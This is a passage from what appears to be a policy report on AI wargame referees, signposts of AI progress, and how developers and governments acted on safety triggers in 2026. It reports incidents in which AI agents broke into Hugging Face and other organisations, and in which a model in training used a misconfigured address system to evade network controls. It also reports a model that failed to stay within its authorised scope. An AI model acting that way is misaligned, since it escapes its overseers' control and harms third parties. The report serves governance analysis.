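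Panda and Reddie see more value in using models to help people play. Models could draft background documents, write fictional news reports between turns, suggest how an opponent might respond, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. Human games would then take less work to prepare, though a model that writes whole scenarios may build the same assumptions into every game.

### Language models as referees

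Somebody also has to decide whether each move works. Prussian war games in the 1820s used tables and dice for this, but by the 1870s many referees relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. The wargaming expert Stephen Downes-Martin calls the referee the dominant player, since the referee's rulings determine the world everyone else has to act in.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much those rulings vary when the referee is a language model. It used 378 actions from nine scripted games about the break-in at Hugging Face. Each action came with a claimed chance of success, which the referee turned into a target on a twenty-sided die. For example, a 70% chance means the player must roll at least 7. A referee that puts the chance at only 60% requires at least 9, so a roll of 7 or 8 succeeds under one ruling and fails under the other. Epstein kept every die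 roll the same and changed only the referee.

When a model acting as referee could adjust a target from the rulebook, rerunning it changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes. When the model set the target by its own judgement, rerunning it changed 14 to 16%. Replacing one model with another added only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The referee's freedom therefore mattered more than the choice between the two models.

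Comparing only success rates can hide these changes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because 24 reversals went one way and 16 went the other.

One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings. If each had a 15% chance of changing when the same referee judged it again, and the changes were independent, the chance that at least one would change is

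1 − 0.85¹⁵ ≈ 91%.

A single change does not necessarily overturn the finding, but how often it appeared changed with every repeat run and with most of the AI referees. Epstein's paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it measures whether referees are consistent, not whether they are right.

Human facilitators also rely on free judgement, and those who ran Intelligence Rising sometimes disagreed on important questions, such as whether an advanced AI system was safe. If they recorded every ruling and its die roll, a second facilitator could later judge the same actions and count how many outcomes depended on who was running the game.

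## Whether the signposts of AI progress can be read in time

Scenarios and games can show a government what an AI race might look like, but its officials still need signposts to notice when one begins. A good signpost distinguishes one future from the others, is hard to manipulate, and appears early enough to act on.

Few signposts are early, convincing and hard to fake. Mass unemployment would be convincing evidence that AI had transformed the economy, and it would be hard to fake, but a government that waited for it would have no time to prepare. A developer's remarks about its next model come much earlier, but they are less reliable because the developer wants to impress investors and reassure regulators.

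### False alarms and misses

A storm can push the reading on a port's tide gauge past thirty centimetres for a day. A port authority that starts building a barrier after one such false alarm may build it decades too soon. Waiting for a ten-year average makes false alarms less likely, but the authority loses years of warning and may miss the date by which it had to start.

The same trade-off applies to AI. Suppose a planner gives a future of very fast AI progress a 20% chance. She watches for one signpost, such as an outside evaluator reporting that AI has doubled the pace of a developer's research. She thinks it would appear in 80% of worlds with fast progress and in 10% of the others. If it appears, the chance of fast progress becomes

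(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%.

If it doesn't appear, the chance falls to 0.04/0.76, or about 5%.

Secrecy weakens both conclusions. If developers hide so much that outsiders would see the signpost in only 40% of the fast worlds, seeing it raises her estimate to just 50%, because true alarms are half as common as before and false alarms are no rarer. Not seeing it lowers her estimate only to 14%, since developers may be concealing their progress. Exaggeration mostly weakens what she can conclude from seeing the signpost. If developers exaggerate so much that it appears in 30% of the slower worlds, and still in 80% of the fast ones, seeing it raises her estimate only to 40%.

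She can also choose how strong the evidence has to be. A low trigger might go off in 95% of the worlds where progress is fast and 30% of the others, while a high trigger might go off in 60% and 3%. The chance of fast progress would be 44% once the low trigger went off and 83% once the high one did, but the high trigger would miss 40% of the fast worlds. It therefore makes sense to use the low trigger for cheap actions, such as hiring more testers, and the high one for restrictions that would do more harm if progress turned out to be slow.

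### Signposts that would change minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose signposts by how much people would learn from them. The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely. Some events met the 10% threshold only if an earlier one had happened, so the answers formed a tree. The team turned the events into 75 questions that could later be settled.

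Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. Even a shocking event scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. A simple version of this measure is the average size of the change. In the earlier example, the planner's signpost would have changed her estimate by about 22 percentage points on average, but the developers' secrecy reduced that to less than 10.

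The team compared 13 of its questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 40. Harm done by AI accounted for 20% of the topics raised in the interviews but only 7% of those on the platforms.

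Even the best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths that the authorities failed to deal with, would settle little. It scored 6.3% of the highest possible value, and the best platform question scored 0.3%. These scores come from only eight people's guesses about how they would react to events that hadn't happened. Nobody can check whether they will change their minds until the first questions resolve in 2030.

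The ranking also does not account for how early a signpost comes. A government can hardly plan to wait for large-scale deaths, however much it would learn from them. A planner using the method would have to discard questions whose answers come too late for the action she has in mind, and these might include the most informative ones.

### RAND's indicators a few months later

Sarma and colleagues list five kinds of development to watch and link each to a question forecasters disagree about. For example, the share of AI research done by AI bears on whether progress could suddenly accelerate. They also describe where each development stood in early 2026, but several of these descriptions are now out of date.

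| What to watch | RAND's reading in early 2026 | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Out of date |
| Automation of AI research | Large reported gains, but people set the direction | Partly out of date, since outsiders have begun to measure the gains |
| Economic value | Some workers more productive, no effect in national statistics | Unclear |
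| Cost of the largest training runs | $100 million to $1 billion | Hard to check, because developers rarely publish costs |
| Abilities that matter for security | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Out of date |

The reading on reasoning was doubtful even when RAND published it. Another chapter of the same report gives two models' scores in February 2026 as roughly 85% and 70% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to resist memorisation. AI has since advanced much further in mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November, that Anthropic's model Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If that is right, AI's mathematical reasoning is no longer "well below expert level".

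The table's reading on security went out of date in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An official who consulted the table in August would still have been reassured. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they want governments to track several indicators in real time. Their table would be safer to use if each reading had an expiry date.

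### From 16 hours to 160

The time horizon is the best-known signpost of AI progress, and it has grown steadily enough to estimate how much warning it gives. A government might want new rules in place before AI can complete software tasks that would take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If it starts when the 50% time horizon reaches 16 hours, it has until the horizon grows tenfold, which takes log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings. The amount of warning therefore depends on how long each doubling takes.

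| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's older long-run estimate | 23 months |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, old set of tasks | 18 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, revised set of tasks | 14 months |
| 4 months | More recent estimates | 13 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 10 months |

The two rows for models since 2023 cover the same period of progress. METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, and this alone shortened the warning by almost four months. Progress may also slow again. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once a training method that has driven recent gains takes up a large share of computing budgets.

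Few legislatures could finish in time at any of these rates. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 860-fold in that time. Legislators who wanted a law in force when the horizon reached 160 hours would have to propose it when the horizon was 11 minutes.

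Governments can set up agencies faster. Britain announced a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023 and turned it into a permanent safety institute that November. At the four-month rate, the measure would double less than twice in those seven months, so a government could start setting up a similar body when the measure reaches about 48 hours and still have it ready in time. A government might therefore pass a general law early to give an agency its powers, but let the agency use them only once the signpost is reached.

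### Why long time horizons are hard to measure

All this assumes that somebody can tell when an AI's time horizon reaches 16 or 48 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures this. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. Each AI then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

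The curve is reliable only where METR has plenty of tasks that some models pass and others fail. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its estimates were already imprecise before then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to 160. The government in the example could not have told whether it was well short of its starting point, at it, or already most of the way to the end.

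In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the analysis, and did not consider the figures robust. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

The trend is more robust than the individual readings. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A trigger based on the pace of growth ("the horizon is doubling in under four months") is therefore less fragile than one based on a level ("the horizon has passed 48 hours").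 A change of tasks like the one in January could still affect it, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more capable people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the pace.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons may have come from this easier range, so a planner shouldn't assume that later doublings will come as fast.

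METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended. In their post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe AI's research abilities as getting harder to measure. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, so METR will probably have to rely on estimates more often just when governments most want a precise answer.

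### High scores and real work

Most tests of AI stop being useful sooner than METR's. The exam-question test MMLU appeared in 2020, when the best-known model scored 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, and later models have scored so close together, just below the experts, that the test hardly distinguishes them. Some of that progress may have come from models having already seen the questions. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which raises the suspicion that the test was in its training data. They also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model on a public leaderboard but released a substantially different one.

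An honest score can mislead too, because most tests use tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train their models on the results. Models have done poorly on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

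Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the gap between AI models' performance on tests and on real tasks. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, it calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google figure. It also finds that OpenAI's real-task figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the tests would predict.

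Part of this gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the time a skilled person new to the project would need, and someone who already knows the work may finish far sooner. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. But a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss. It equals about five doublings, so a government that treats a 160-hour time horizon as a sign that AI can replace month-long projects could be nearly two years early, even if AI improves as fast on real work as on the tests. The test results may be more accurate for a government worried about hacking, where success is usually easy to check.

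### Progress inside the companies

The most useful signpost for a sudden acceleration is how much AI speeds up AI research itself, but almost all the evidence is inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so the average depends on which tasks researchers delegate. It can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn to delegate only the tasks agents do well, and it can understate improvement if they start delegating harder ones.

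A higher success rate does not translate directly into faster progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the field as a whole has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is modest, given that the agents' success rate doubled in seven months.

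The figures for Anthropic look more dramatic. METR's staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026, with access to unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait hours for a training run.

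The estimate also depends on choices that the headline doesn't show. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Naam mentions economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs, though METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause it.

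Outsiders could not have made this estimate, because METR's public tracker covers only public models. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. At the fastest rate in the table, if a company keeps its best model private for three months, the public signpost lags by one doubling.

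Readers can't check METR's conclusion either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that describing what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is self-serving, since the information is also commercially valuable, but it is plausible. Publishing the total speed-up without its causes would give governments most of what they need while helping rivals much less.

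A company that measures its own progress also chooses how to word the result. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document said it was plausible that the factor exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When the uncertainty is this wide, the choice of how to round an estimate may determine whether a trigger counts as met.

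Outside evaluators can avoid some of these problems by running experiments. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR assigned them at random to an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, and it compares one model with another rather than with no AI. But the random assignment means researchers can't raise the result by choosing easier work, and METR could repeat the experiment with every new model.

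### Will anyone agree that the alarm has sounded?

Even with better measurements, people may not agree that artificial general intelligence is close. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that no event before its arrival would create such agreement. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those in a room with two other people who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people learn little from a fire alarm that they couldn't learn from smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

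Yudkowsky expected many signs of progress in AI, but no signal that everyone would recognize as a warning. Even people at the forefront of a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Most experts are further from the frontier than the Wrights were, so Yudkowsky expected many of them to keep saying that advanced AI was decades away until shortly before it arrived.

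In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave reasons to expect clearer warnings. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, others will have built slightly worse ones that are already enormously useful. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, governments would see AI's effects in output, jobs and accidents well before the most dangerous systems arrived.

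Events since then support Christiano's view of the evidence and Yudkowsky's view of whether people would agree on it. AI has improved through many visible steps, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a warning that anyone could understand. But in November 2026, Zvi read METR's findings about Anthropic as a sign that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help. Naam, who knew of the same findings, argued that the charts pointing to imminent superintelligence were badly misleading. Both are well informed, and waiting for them to agree could delay a minister's decision for a long time.

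She could instead look for signposts that would persuade both sides. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, superforecasters sceptical of the danger cared most about concrete harm, while worried experts gave more weight to AI's abilities and to whether developers could control it. One question that both groups rated highly was whether, by 2030, AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for example through asset freezes affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. If that happened, it might well settle the argument, but it would be very late to start drafting a law.

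## What developers and governments did when signposts were passed

People who disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive may still agree on what to do if a particular sign of it appears. An if-then commitment records that agreement as a promise to take a stated action if a specified trigger occurs. Karnofsky (2024) describes the usual form, in which a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if necessary. In an earlier Carnegie Endowment essay, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he argues that a company can make this promise without believing that the danger is close.

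By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would write similar ones. Models have since reached some of the triggers, so one can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

### From a capability to a safeguard

A framework needs a capability threshold, a way of testing whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard that the developer must then apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards for this threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, include software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model.

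| Developer | Threshold | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability threshold | Helps people with basic training make biological weapons | Filters, access controls and security |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
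| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Could cause severe harm in cyberattacks if nobody restricts it | Early-warning tests, then a plan to reduce the risk |

The design worked at least once. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the requirement led it to develop better filters. This is a self-assessment, but a plausible one, because staff could not launch the model until the filters were ready. Anthropic also found the cost reasonable, so the case is not evidence of what a developer would do if a safeguard were very expensive.

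### Thresholds that a developer can move

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that it loosened several triggers. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Since October 2024 it has required only further tests for such a model, because it decided that the capability was less dangerous at that level than it had thought. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed them. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

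Anthropic gives a defensible reason for each change. For example, it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. But outsiders have trouble telling whether a change is a sensible correction or just convenient for the company when the company writes the trigger, runs the test and can revise both.

The trigger for automated research has been the hardest to define. A model meets this trigger if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, progress that normally multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 each year would instead multiply it by 81, because two years of growth (9 × 9) would fit into one.

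Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the pace of progress has to actually double, not just be twice what it would have been without AI. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its normal pace and AI brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be met, even though half the progress would depend on AI. This makes sense for a trigger meant to detect runaway growth, but less sense for a government that worries about how much of the research people still control.

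The wording matters because METR's figure from one of Anthropic's indicators is 1.97, so close to two that a small change in definition could determine whether the company has reached its own trigger.

### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic went beyond safeguards and said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

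On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold with version 3.0, which contained no unconditional pledge to pause.

The company gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had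 judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic says that if one developer pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

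The argument's timing angered critics more than the argument itself. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to such promises by AI developers. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader pointed out that Anthropic could have made the original promise depend on its competitors, but had chosen not to. The reader called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

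Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, so competition was no surprise in 2026. It had expected them to copy its policy in a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months, so the pledge had influenced people who took it at face value. Anthropic's next pledge will influence them less because it withdrew this one as the trigger came near. But it did so openly and before the higher levels applied, which is better than keeping the pledge and ignoring it.

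### What the competitor clauses leave open

Version 3.0 and its successors contain two promises to delay. Both promises depend on rivals and apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
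- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it matches their protections.

The most likely situation falls between these. AI Futures Project judged that the top American companies were within about two months of one another in 2025, which is hardly a clear lead. The second promise no longer applies if even one rival is careless. In a close race with one careless competitor, Anthropic has promised only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

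OpenAI's clause instead lets the company lower its requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the framework's April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

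Each clause is reasonable by itself, but together they could let one company's carelessness weaken protections at the others. Suppose developer C releases a powerful model with few protections. Developer B uses its clause to relax its requirements partway. Developer A promised to match its competitors only if all of them could make a strong case for safety, so its promise no longer applies. A and B may both end up with weaker protections than they wanted without breaking their commitments.

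Mutual promises may also never take effect. If two developers each promise to be careful once the other is, both keep their promises even if neither is ever careful. One developer has to be careful first, or both have to start on an agreed date.

### The first "Critical" model

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cyber capability. OpenAI's next threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can, without human guidance, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies as "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

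The break-in at Hugging Face in July raised the question of whether an OpenAI model had already passed this level. One expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* said that on "a plain reading" of the threshold it had, because the AI had worked through a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. But the definition is open to argument, since one company's servers are not "many" critical systems, and nobody has said how well protected a target has to be to count as "hardened". OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models met the standard.

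On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its next model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules before confirming that the model met the threshold. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

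OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026). It limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 5 November it released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI had used this model to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company planned to give the model to all approved customers of its security programme within weeks.

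Reaching the highest threshold therefore changed who could use which of Astra's abilities, and delayed its release by perhaps a few weeks. Fortune reported in 2025 that, under an earlier rule, OpenAI would not have released a model above "medium risk". But that rule graded models with their safeguards in place, so a restricted Astra might have passed it too.

Restricting access is a sensible response if the restrictions hold, because defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. But it does little to protect against a model that acts on its own inside the company, before there are any customers to vet. This was the danger at Hugging Face, and OpenAI dealt with it mainly by pausing.

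### What set off each pause

Public accounts allow a fair reconstruction of the main pauses in 2026.

| Action | When | What seems to have led to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs that can execute code or use tools to reach the internet | July | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Summer, disclosed 31 August | Its models' break-ins at three organisations |
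| OpenAI stops Astra work that lacks stricter security | 7 August | The preset Critical threshold |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run | Announced 18 August | Both the break-in and the threshold |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | September | A model in training evaded network controls |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Results of internal tests |

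Only the action of 7 August followed directly from a trigger written in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. But the break-in a few weeks earlier had probably also made OpenAI more cautious about a doubtful result.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both causes for the training pause. The pause applied to the company's latest models intended for release, not just to Astra. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, which it estimates uses computing power equal to about 20% of the amount being monitored. A rival that skips such monitoring saves that money, which puts pressure on any developer that has promised to continue it.

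The September pause was a response to one or more incidents, though news reports differ on which. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account, describes how a model in training used a misconfigured address system to get past the barriers around it and gain limited internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press had linked the pause to other incidents, in which agents probed American government websites over the summer.

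GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear case. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dropped an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists holding back the model among the steps the company had taken to pace its work. A test result led to the decision, but outsiders had no published pass mark to compare it with. Epoch AI has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision did not end the series.

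Outside pressure is harder to trace. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily", which suggests nobody there had demanded a delay. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in only in September, after the first pauses. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI knew it would have to explain itself publicly.

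In these cases, developers generally added protections and restricted access after a model crossed a threshold, and stopped training after an incident. A planner should therefore write triggers for incidents as well as capabilities, and include a condition for resuming training. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that outsiders could not check.

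Both companies also rewrote their rules as their models approached the higher thresholds. Anthropic replaced its policy in February, before its models reached them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August, after the break-in and the finding that Astra might be Critical.

### Triggers in law

Governments have written some triggers of their own, though few of them concern what a model can do.

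| Measure | What sets it off | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | The developer notifies the European Commission, then assesses and reduces serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | A report within 72 hours |
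| White House accord | No threshold in press accounts | Internal controls and outside audits, voluntarily |
| US–China channel | An AI incident | Contact between the two governments |

The EU's trigger is useful because a developer can count calculations before it finishes training and can't easily dispute the total. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and has been able to enforce its rules with fines since August 2026. That power depends on officials' judgement, so no particular test result triggers it.

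The July break-in exposes a gap in California's law. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also qualify, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that neither definition covers agents that broke into another company but hurt nobody.

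The same law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a breach. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Making voluntary commitments legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for such laws, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise sets out risk tiers and incident reporting separately from the company's main safety policy.

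Voluntary frameworks may still have had more effect by influencing these laws than through their own triggers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, discuss how Anthropic's policy influenced the Californian, New York and European rules, all of which now require developers to have a similar framework. None of the measures in the table makes a developer stop automatically when a model reaches a stated capability.

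The White House accord and the US–China channel are even weaker triggers. The channel could become a useful trigger if both governments agreed which incidents they must report to each other and how quickly.

### Trip wires and reviews

Sarma and colleagues want "explicit triggers for reassessment", but doubt that indicators should act as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute what they mean when the time comes, and that the right response depends on circumstances.

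The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires people to meet and reconsider but leaves the response open. The events of 2026 support their doubts to some extent, since experts argued over the word "hardened". *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* offers another example but draws the opposite lesson. It argues that someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done so and nobody paused for that reason, so the post says developers should honour the promise now. A sceptic could answer that deception in an artificial test is less alarming than what people had in mind in 2020, which is the sort of dispute that Sarma and colleagues expect.

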